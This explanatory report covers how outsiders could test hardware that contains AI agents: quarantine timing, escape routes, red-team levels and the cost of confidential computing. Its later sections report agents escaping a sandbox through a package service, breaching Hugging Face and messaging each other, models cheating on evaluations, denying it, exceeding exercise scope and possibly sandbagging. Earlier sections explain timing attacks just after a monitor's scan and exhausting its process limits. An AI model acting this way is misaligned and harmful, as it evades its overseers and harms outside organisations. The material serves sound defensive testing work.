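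The recorder can use its own clock to time the gap between the first and last forbidden packets. But some violations, such as opening a forbidden file, start inside the server, so timing them involves both the server's clock and the recorder's. Any difference between the two clocks becomes an error in the measured time. If the server's clock is 5 milliseconds ahead of the recorder's, an 8-millisecond quarantine will appear to take 3. Argus writes timestamps in nanoseconds, but that precision doesn't correct a difference between the clocks.

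The Precision Time Protocol, a standard method for synchronizing clocks over a network, can bring them within about a microsecond of each other on suitable hardware. The tester can also check the result by having the server send a permitted packet immediately before the forbidden action, so that the recorder times the beginning and the end with the same clock.

The product's logs still help show when the delay occurred. If the recorder shows that an escape lasted 1.8 seconds, and the logs show that the decision came 5 milliseconds before the block, almost all of the delay came before the decision. This would be useful to the vendor and to any customer who can shorten the pause between scans.

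### Making the monitor work hard

A busy monitor responds more slowly because requests wait in line. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time to handle a request is *S*/(1 − *u*), where *S* is the time on an idle machine and *u* is the share of capacity in use. A check that takes 0.1 milliseconds on an idle machine would average 0.5 milliseconds at 80% load and 10 milliseconds at 99%. Real systems don't follow this formula exactly, but delays tend to rise steeply near full capacity.

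Outsiders would need powerful equipment to generate enough traffic for a test. Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* describes a test of Envoy, the program underlying Sentry's gateway. Tetrate sells products based on Envoy, so it has an interest in the result, but it used separate machines to generate the load and published its settings. Its test network reached only about 77 gigabits per second, less than a fifth of the DPU's rated speed, so testing NVIDIA's claims at full load would require a faster network.

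Tetrate's results also suggest that a gateway might slow down first in the software that reads requests. With 5-megabyte responses, one processor core on the DPU handled 6.6 gigabits of encrypted traffic per second, and moving the encryption to dedicated hardware raised this to 13.6. In a separate comparison with smaller responses and a filter that reads the contents of requests, the same change brought a gain of only 11%. The filter runs in software on the DPU's cores, so faster encryption could not help it much. Sentry's gateway also has to read what agents send, so its processors could reach their limit before the network does, even though it runs on the newer BlueField-4, which has 64 cores instead of 16.

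An attacker may be able to burden the monitor without sending much traffic. Argus has configurable limits on the number of processes, threads and open files it tracks, and it sends a warning when it reaches one. A tester should have the agent start enough dummy processes to exceed the process limit, then commit the violation from an additional process.

The tester should also have many agents break the rules at the same moment. If the monitor handles quarantines one after another and each takes 5 milliseconds, the 200th agent keeps its connection for one second. The tester should report the time for the last agent, because the average would be about half as long.

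Different kinds of detection need separate results. A written rule against an address can trigger on the first packet. Argus also has an alert for connections that carry too much data, which can trigger only after the traffic passes a threshold the operator sets. If the threshold is 100 megabytes, at least that much will have left before the alert, however fast the hardware is. When an AI model looks for drift, people may disagree about which message was the violation. The tester has to settle this in writing before the test, or the vendor can later argue for a starting point that makes the latency look shorter.

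The published result should include the time for every trial, because a median or an average can hide a rare failure. A change can also affect the slowest cases differently from typical ones. In Tetrate's test, for example, hardware encryption reduced the 99th percentile of delay more than the median. Trials in which the quarantine never happens must stay in the data, perhaps recorded as "longer than 60 seconds". Leaving them out would make a monitor that misses half of all violations look as fast as one that catches them all.

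### How many trials are enough

Suppose a vendor claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 quarantines take longer than 10 milliseconds. Let *p* be the true share that run over the limit. If *n* trials are independent, the chance that all of them finish on time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The tester wants a run of successes so long that a bad product would be unlikely to produce it. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a chance of at most 5%:

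(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001, this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials without an overrun. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, that result would happen no more than 5% of the time. The number of trials needed is roughly 3/*p*. The tester needs 299 clean trials to show that fewer than 1 in 100 run over, and 29,956 to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 do.

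These numbers are manageable. If running a trial and resetting the machine takes one minute, 2,995 trials take about 50 hours. Testing three levels of load with three kinds of detector takes nine times as long, or almost 19 days on one machine. If the tester has to reinstall the server after each attack, and this takes 10 minutes, the same program would take about six months, so the tester would need several machines or fewer combinations.

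The tester can allow for one late quarantine by deciding at the outset to run 4,742 trials instead of 2,995. The test then supports the same conclusion even if one quarantine is late. Extending the test only after finding a late quarantine in the first 2,995 trials would give the product a second chance and weaken the evidence.

The formula holds only if the trials are independent and represent the violations that will happen in real use. Both conditions can easily fail. A tester who repeats one upload 2,995 times learns little about other uploads. Trials on one machine in one afternoon would miss a maintenance job that slows the DPU every night.

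Regular timing can also distort the result. If Argus scans once a second and the test script attacks exactly every 60 seconds, every attack may fall at nearly the same point in the scanning cycle. The measured delay could then be close to zero in every trial, or close to a full second in every trial. Random pauses between trials solve this problem for accidental violations. But a hostile agent that worked out the schedule would attack just after a scan, when the delay is longest, so the tester should also run trials at that moment and report their results separately.

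### What counts as fast enough

How much an agent can do in a given time depends partly on how fast its model runs. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI began a limited preview of a service running the model at about 750 tokens per second. That is up to 14 times its usual speed, which implies a usual speed of around 54 tokens per second. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's own chip ran GPT-OSS 120B, a smaller model, with as little as 0.69 milliseconds between tokens, compared with 1.87 milliseconds on the other system tested.

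| Model and speed | Tokens in 10 ms | Tokens in 1 second | Tokens in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, usual speed (about 54 per second) | 0.5 | 54 | 1,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (about 750 per second) | 7.5 | 750 | 22,500 |
| GPT-OSS 120B on Jalapeño, fastest setting (1,459 per second) | 15 | 1,459 | 43,800 |

A short command might be 15 tokens long. At the usual speed, GPT-5.6 Sol would need about 280 milliseconds to write one, so a 10-millisecond quarantine would arrive well before the agent could respond to it. At the fastest speed in the table, writing the command would take about 10 milliseconds. The full response would take longer because the model must first receive and read the latest output.

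An agent can write a script in advance, and the script then runs at the speed of the server's processor, so faster inference doesn't speed it up. Faster inference mainly helps an agent adapt, for example by trying another route when it finds one closed. In the second that a quarantine takes, an agent used to have time to write a command or two, but at 750 tokens per second it can write a new script of several dozen lines.

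Monitors can use faster chips too. In OpenAI's test, with roughly 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the new chip returned a complete response in 1.03 seconds, versus 1.80 on the other system. A monitor that read that much of an agent's history and reasoned at that length would still leave the agent about a second to act before the monitor responded. A small classifier that answers only "allow" or "block" could be much faster, though it might make more mistakes.

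The change matters most when a person has to approve the quarantine. If someone takes 30 seconds to read an alert and press a button, an agent can write 1,600 tokens in that time at the usual speed, or 22,500 on the Ultrafast service. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Cyber Defenders Need to Move at 'Turbo Speed'* that OpenAI is urging organizations to automate more of their security work over the coming months. If a company still requires human approval, the test has to include the time the approver takes to respond, including overnight.

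## How could outsiders test whether containment holds?

Before testing containment, outsiders have to define what would count as an escape. They then have to look for escape routes that none of the trials used, because a quarantine can be fast in every trial and still leave such a route open.

### Five possible results

Suppose again that an agent may read a company's sales database but may not send any of it outside. The tester puts a marked copy of the data on the server and has one agent try to send it out while other agents do ordinary work.

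| Result | What the tester sees | Did containment hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | No marked data reaches the recorder outside the server | Yes |
| Detected and stopped | Some data leaves, but the quarantine comes before the loss reaches a limit set in advance | Yes, within that limit |
| Detected too late | An alert arrives after the loss has passed the limit | No |
| Missed | The data leaves and no alert arrives | No |
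| Harmless work stopped by mistake | The monitor cuts off an agent doing permitted work | Yes, but the customer loses work |

Before the test, the tester has to set a limit on how much data may leak. The limit might be 100 records for a customer list, and it is zero for a password.

A missed attack is the hardest result to notice in ordinary use, because it leaves the customer nothing to investigate. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, described a red team's attack on an organization with mature defenses. The organization never detected the team, even when the team tried to trigger a security response, so from its own alerts it would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

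Asking an agent what it did is a poor substitute for recording its actions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines models that had broken the rules of cybersecurity tasks. When asked, the models did not consistently admit breaking the rules, and they described doing so as wrong less than half the time.

### A thousand wrongful stops a day

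If a monitor judges one million harmless actions a day and wrongly stops 0.1% of them, it stops 1,000 harmless actions daily. A vendor could truthfully call this monitor 99.9% accurate on harmless work. If a person needs five minutes to check each stop and release the agent, a day's stops take about 83 hours to clear, which is a full day's work for more than ten people.

Real violations are probably rare, which makes the alerts even harder to use. If ten more actions that day are violations and the monitor catches all of them, only 10 of its 1,010 stops, or about 1%, are justified. After so many false alarms, staff will probably start releasing stopped agents without looking closely.

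Long tasks are the most likely to be wrongly stopped. If the monitor's mistakes are independent and a task takes 200 actions, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. To get down to one wrongful stop a day, this company would need an error rate of one in a million. By the same rule that gives the number of trials for late quarantines, confirming that rate would take about three million harmless actions without a mistake. That is only three days of the company's traffic, so a tester could run the trial by replaying recorded work.

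The vendor should report misses and wrongful stops at the same setting. AISI's cheating study is an example of how to measure both. AISI revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI still treats its counts as lower bounds. Using the same method, outsiders could test Sentry's drift-detecting AI models on violations that NVIDIA has not seen.

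### Every route to an effect

Complete mediation is the principle that every route to an effect must pass through an enforcement point, because even a perfect gateway can't stop an agent that can go around it.

NVIDIA's reference design puts the DPU on the only path between the agent's server and the model. For other effects, such as data leaving the company, the tester needs to map every possible cause by working backward from the effects that the policy forbids.

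| Possible route | Enforcement point | How a tester could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic through the DPU | OpenShell's supervisor, then Sentry's gateway | Send marked requests to permitted and forbidden addresses |
| Second network card or management port | None, unless the operator adds one | Inspect the machine and record traffic on every port |
| Direct links between AI chips | Largely outside the DPU | Trace the cables and try to reach a neighboring machine |
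| Shared storage | DOCA Vault, if installed | Write a marked file and look for it from another agent's machine |
| Approved services | The gateway checks the request, but the service decides what happens next | List everything the service can reach and record its own outgoing traffic |
| Output that people act on | The person who reads it | Follow what staff do with the agent's scripts and reports |

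A simple experiment can find some of the routes out of a server that the DPU doesn't control. The tester sets the DPU to block all traffic, takes full control of the server and sends marked packets from every port. Any marked packet that arrives outside took one of these routes. The experiment can't find a route through an approved service, because blocking all traffic closes that route too.

### The escape of July 2026

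OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment through an approved service (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the classifiers that normally stop them from pursuing dangerous cyber work. The environment had no direct internet access, but agents could install software packages through an internal service. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers.

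OpenAI later published a technical report with the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the agents. Staff investigate and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity makes the package service unavailable. OpenAI finds that an intruder has administrator control of it and takes it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests after making fixes. |
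| July 8 | Agents begin reaching the internet through a different flaw in the package service. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the two, informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |

By the definitions above, OpenAI detected the escape too late. Containment came 12 days after the agents first accessed the internet, and by then they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

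On July 9, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got around them through the package service. A tester who examined only those controls that day would have concluded that they worked.

The dates also show that retesting only the known attack can miss other routes. OpenAI had closed the routes it found in early July, but agents got out by another one the day after the tests resumed. Agents in separate runs had also been using the package service to leave each other messages, so a map of routes should include those between agents.

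### Which part failed?

When a marked file gets out, the hardware may have failed to enforce a decision, the policy may have allowed the upload, or the detector may not have recognized the file. To find out which, the tester can repeat the attempt under a policy that forbids everything. If the file still gets out, the fault lies in the hardware, its software or the wiring. If the file stays in, the tester can check whether the original policy permitted the original request. If it did, the policy is at fault. If it didn't and the monitor never reacted, the detector is the likely problem.

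AISI had a policy failure of its own in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Because AISI's policy allowed internet access, a DPU enforcing that policy would have let the model connect. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests.

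A sound policy also fails if nobody applies it. In one exercise, the security company Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but according to OpenAI, a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the internet. The fictional target in one test also happened to share its name with a real domain. An outside tester should check that the environment is contained before running an attacker inside it.

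OpenAI's June 27 alert doesn't fit any of the three categories, because the detector worked and people decided to let the run continue. A test of containment therefore has to include the staff who receive the alerts. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian government, tells organizations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and to make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test.

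### Four levels of testing

Conformance testing checks whether the product follows the rules its operator wrote. Gulf News notes that OpenShell permits nothing by default, so the tester should try unlisted files, addresses, programs, tools and credentials as well as the permitted ones. A policy covering 40 services, 4 kinds of request and 10 programs has 1,600 combinations, which a script could test in about 27 minutes at one per second. A pass shows that the product applied those rules correctly to those requests while everything was working and nobody was attacking it.

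This level depends on precise rules. NVIDIA says Sentry also validates that an agent operates according to its "designed intent", but outsiders can't test that unless the intent is written down.

At the next level, the tester checks whether the system fails closed (blocks everything) or fails open (lets everything through) during faults and restarts. The tester restarts the DPU in the middle of an upload, interrupts a firmware update, fills the disk that stores the logs, loads a damaged policy and cuts the link to the machine that supplies new policies. The moments after a restart need special attention because the network may start working before the rules have loaded. With OpenShell, the tester can disconnect the supervisor and confirm that the sandbox freezes the agent.

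Agents can cause faults, as they did when their activity brought down OpenAI's package service, so the tester should let an agent try to overload each component. The tester should also use the settings that customers use, because some operators will be tempted to let a DPU fail open. If 200 agents depend on one DPU, failing closed during a two-minute restart interrupts all of them. A pass shows that the limits held under the faults tested.

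At the level above, capable AI agents and human red teams attempt a forbidden goal, such as getting the marked file out. To test Sentry and not just OpenShell, they must start with control of the server. The AI agents should have their safeguards turned off, because otherwise a pass may only mean that the model refused to attack. Human teams remain useful because they can trick staff or notice that a procedure makes no sense. A pass shows these attackers did not reach the goal with the access, time and budget they had.

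Agents may test their limits without being asked. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated without being prompted to. Some targeted systems unrelated to the task, and some worked around the restrictions on their network access.

The last level gives the attacker physical access, including time to open the machine, attach instruments and replace parts. This level matters mainly for limits on exported chips. The tests can destroy chips, so the laboratory needs several. A pass shows that one laboratory did not succeed with the equipment, chips and weeks it had. Research on secure chips suggests that a later laboratory might.

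A product that passes a harder level can still fail an easier one. For example, a chip that survives months in a laboratory may let traffic through while it restarts.

### The UK network tests of December 2026

The best public evidence of what AI attackers can do is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), which describes two OpenAI models attacking the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. Breaking out of a well-defended server would require many of the same skills as breaking into a network.

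The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range has separate corporate, management and research sections, with protections such as a dedicated machine for administrators. AISI did not plant a way in. The models started with a network connection but no login credentials, and their only instruction was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section.

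| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's remaining run. Internet access was off in every run.

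Several conditions helped the models. Their safeguards were off, the systems lacked recent patches, and one Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. This access would suit a test of Sentry, which NVIDIA says keeps working after the server has been compromised. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

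For a customer of NVIDIA, the most important condition is that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no AI that responded to intrusions. Sentry is sold for its active response, so the result doesn't show whether it would have stopped these models. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre similarly said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

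### Failure rates and failed attacks

Random trials give a failure rate because the tester draws them from a defined population, such as a month of recorded requests. The sampled requests resemble the rest, so the tester can estimate how often the product will fail on those too.

A red team searches for failures rather than sampling requests at random. Each failed attempt helps the team choose the next one, so the attempts aren't independent, and they aren't drawn from a defined population. Suppose a gateway mishandles one request in a billion. Random testing would almost certainly miss the flaw, and the tester could correctly report a tiny failure rate. An attacker who found that request could use it every time. A red team that finds nothing therefore hasn't shown that the failure rate is zero.

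AI attackers fall in between, because a tester can reset the range and run the same model again. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate on that range is at least about 78%. Mythos 5 had 9 incidents in 43 runs, a rate of 21% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Each rate applies only to one model with one set of instructions in one environment. AISI notes that better tools around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results on Zero Energy.

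Repeated testing is affordable. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 would take 299 runs without a breach, which would cost about $50,000 at $168 each. The runs would take 192 days on one installation, or about ten days on 20 copies. Runs in which the model fails to breach containment might cost more, since the model may use its whole budget.

### How long a clean result lasts

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, AISI had reported that a model could complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

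Someone who tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have got a perfectly clean result. Even tests of the same model can leave different impressions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could threaten real systems, but reported no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. In AISI's test, the model beat a hardened network in every completed run. The targets were different, so these findings don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the first might have trusted hardening too much.

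AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that this length doubled roughly every 4.7 months before Claude Mythos Preview, or almost sixfold growth in a year. AISI cautions that the 4.7-month estimate rests on a small number of models, though it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. Later models were too good for the task suite to measure properly, so recent growth may have been faster.

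Safeguards on commercial models won't keep the Astra models' cyber abilities away from attackers for long. Haigh, quoted by Help Net Security, estimates that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the leading ones and will probably match those abilities during 2027.

A containment result should state its date, the names of the attacking models and their budget. The tester should repeat the agent tests when a much stronger model appears, even if the product hasn't changed. Conformance test results stay valid longer because they depend mainly on the version of the product and its policy.

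### Agents that recognize a test

A clean result is also less reliable if the agent knew it was in a test. Agents can learn a lot about where they are. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in its sandbox had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures.

Anthropic checks whether its models are aware of being tested, looking both inside the models and at what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

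Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes Anthropic's warning that a model might deliberately underperform to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. If an agent did this in a containment test, the containment product would look stronger than it is.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the AISI incident and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. They advise evaluators to count such attacks as important evidence anyway. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about what is expected of them in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable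 tests. For these models, a test of whether agents stay within their limits would overstate how often they exceed them.

Telling the agent to break out removes some of the uncertainty, because the test then measures whether it can escape rather than whether it would choose to. The agent could still hold back, so the tester can check for this by adding a second installation with a weakness the agent can normally find. If the agent regularly breaks the weakened copy but never the real one, its failure to break the real one is more believable. If it breaks neither, the tester has learned little about the product. A clever agent might guess which copy is which, so the tester should also hire a human red team and pay the team more if it gets out.

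## How could outsiders measure the overhead?

Even if hardware reliably confines an AI agent, its overhead must be low enough that companies leave it switched on. Overhead includes lost throughput (work finished per second), added delay, power, memory, extra hardware and legitimate work stopped by mistake. Vendors usually quote a single percentage, but one kind of overhead can fall while another rises.

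Most of the public measurements concern confidential computing, which is meant to shield work from the machine's owner. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested it on the B200, one of NVIDIA's GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. In one test, turning it on cut the chip's power draw by 21%, from 687 to 543 watts, because the chip was often idle. It also produced 39% fewer tokens per second, so the energy used per token (power divided by tokens per second) rose by about 29%.

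A test that measures only the server also leaves out the cost of the DPU, as does Akamai's claim of zero overhead. Suppose moving security software to a DPU frees 10% of a server's main processors, so that the server can do about 11% more work. The move saves money if the DPU adds 5% to the cost of the server, but loses money if it adds 15%. Such a test can also miss delays. If the DPU added 5 milliseconds to each call, an agent that called its model 1,000 times would lose five seconds, but the server's processors would look no busier.

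### What NVIDIA and others measured

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) advertises confidential computing at "98% of performance" on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. The table in the same post shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, so 98% is close to the best case. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token but gives no figures. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes performance as "comparable to unencrypted models" and says the technology extends to the newer Rubin generation.

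Researchers outside NVIDIA began with the H100, from the older Hopper generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich with support from Intel, found losses of 4–8% that shrank as the chip handled more requests together or longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200, a later Hopper chip. Engineers at Anonym, a Mozilla company, measured higher losses of 15% and 17.5% on two models, using an H100 rented from Google's cloud (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*). *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Murcia and IBM, found the largest losses when one H100 switched repeatedly among three models.

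The main outside measurements for Blackwell come from companies that sell confidential computing or services built on it. Asad and Grunseid work at one of them, Confidential.ai. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) comes from Phala, and *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) comes from Tinfoil. These companies would benefit from reporting low overhead, so the high figures they published are fairly credible.

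The table shows how much throughput each test lost when confidential computing was on. SGLang and vLLM are programs that serve AI models to users.

| Study | Chips and model | Software and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100, Llama2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100, Qwen3-30B | 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
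| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100, three small models | Frequent switching between models | 31–41% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, Qwen3.5-397B | Patched SGLang, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, Qwen3-8B | Standard SGLang, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Patched SGLang, 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300, several models | vLLM, various loads | 1–28% |
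| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s, Kimi K2.6 | vLLM, 1 request | 48% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s, Kimi K2.6 | vLLM, 32 requests at once | 30% |

Some of these figures differ from those in the original papers because researchers calculate percentages differently. Wang and colleagues write that throughput on Mistral-7B "drops by 17.7%", but they divided the difference by the slower speed. Dividing by the normal speed, as most readers would expect, gives 15.0%. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues say throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential computing, which means that confidential computing reduced it by 31–41%.

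### Why the results differ so much

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic inside the GPU. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. But the server's main processor has to send commands and data to the GPU over an encrypted link, which adds a fixed delay to each transfer. Verma and Drean found that sending a B300 one command and waiting for the result took 55 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 14 normally.

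The effect on the whole job depends on how much of its time goes to these crossings. Let a normal run take 1 unit of time, and let *f* be the share of it that enforcement makes *s* times slower. The rest of the run still takes 1 − *f*, and the slowed part takes *fs*, so the total time is:

1 − *f* + *fs*

With *s* = 4 and *f* = 2%, the total is 0.98 + 0.08 = 1.06, so the job takes 6% longer. With *f* = 30%, it is 0.70 + 1.20 = 1.90, so the job takes 90% longer. A vendor's figure of 6% and a customer's figure of 90% could therefore both be correct for the same chip.

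Asad and Grunseid's results for a model with 9 billion parameters fit the formula well, but they inferred the number of commands per step, about 185, from the slowdown itself. They say this number matches the number of pieces into which vLLM splits each step. In normal mode, each step took 4.51 milliseconds and each command took 3.45 microseconds, so *f* was about 14%. Confidential mode made each command about 4.6 times slower. The formula therefore predicts a 50% increase in step time, and the measured increase was 51%. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, their figure of 12 extra microseconds per command implies an added 2.2 milliseconds, but the step took 3.7 milliseconds longer. An outsider could check the explanation by counting the commands in normal mode and predicting the slowdown before measuring it.

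Serving many requests together lowers *f*, because each command then sets off more arithmetic. With Kimi K2.6, confidential mode increased the delay between tokens by 118% for a single request but only 49% for 32 requests with longer prompts. Software can also record a sequence of commands and replay it with one command. In Asad and Grunseid's synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

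Faster chips raise *f* because they speed up the arithmetic but not the crossings. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, although the two tests used different versions of vLLM. Results for one generation may therefore understate the loss on the next, and none of these studies covers Rubin.

The formula assumes that the slow part and the rest of the work run one after the other, but serving software often overlaps them. It normally copies each finished token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode the software has to wait for the copy, which stalls the GPU at every token. This is the main reason standard SGLang lost 34–39%. A patch that moves the waiting to a separate worker cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as in normal mode.

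Delay can also grow far more than throughput falls. When Wang and colleagues sent 32 requests at once to Qwen3-30B, confidential mode reduced throughput by 13%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 2.9 seconds to 20.8 seconds. Requests had to queue because the server reached its capacity sooner. Wang and colleagues reasonably call this load unrepresentative of steady use, but a customer who sized a system from the throughput figure alone could easily run into the same delays.

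Little is known about the slowest requests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they report only averages and medians, and NVIDIA's table gives only medians for delay. In some plots of confidential computing on ordinary processors, Chrapek and colleagues left out about 0.64% of their samples as outliers, which they attribute to variability in memory encryption. Those samples are part of the overhead, and they would matter most to a customer who needs every reply on time.

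### Training on several GPUs

Companies train large models on many GPUs that constantly exchange results, so training could slow down more than serving. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with a trusted execution environment (TEE) as without one. For GPT-2 XL, an old language model, it took 41.6 times as long. Sending data in larger batches reduced that figure to 3.03.

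Those figures come from an emulation. NVIDIA had not released the drivers needed to run several GPUs in confidential mode, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs. They checked the emulation against real confidential computing on a single H100, but that check could not test the exchange of results between GPUs, which was the part that mattered.

Tests on real hardware found much smaller losses:

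| Study | Chips | Training job | Result with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 18% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, small add-on only | 32% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 21% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, small add-on only | 30% less throughput |
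| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B model, 16-bit numbers | Steps take 13% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41B model, 8-bit numbers | Steps take 24% longer |

The models differ from those in the emulation, but the emulation was probably far too pessimistic. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reduced the speed of large transfers between B200s by only 10–18%.

The two companies disagree about the cause of the remaining loss. Asad and Grunseid attribute it entirely to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean point out that Hopper chips do not encrypt that traffic, yet each small exchange between them takes 9–13 microseconds longer in confidential mode, almost the same delay as on Blackwell. This suggests that much of the overhead comes from setting up each exchange, and that faster encryption wouldn't remove it.

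For Hopper, NVIDIA promises "full 8-GPU performance" in confidential mode. This could mean that customers lose no speed, or only that all eight GPUs can work together. Verma and Drean's results for the H200 contradict the first meaning.

### Estimates that nobody has measured

Supporters of more ambitious mechanisms also quote low overheads, but they have much less evidence. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits across an AI chip. Each circuit would block part of the chip's work unless it had recently received a valid license. Petrie estimates that each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking the license's signature. Ten thousand circuits would use at most 400 million of the roughly 80 billion transistors in an H100, or about 0.5%.

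The arithmetic is right, but nobody has built such a chip. The estimate leaves out power use and the wiring that would carry licenses to the circuits. It also leaves out the risk that the circuits would slow the calculations they guard, although Petrie suggests placing them where a small delay wouldn't matter. A university lab could test much of this without manufacturing anything, by adding the circuits to an open-source processor design and using standard chip-design software to compare area, power and maximum speed.

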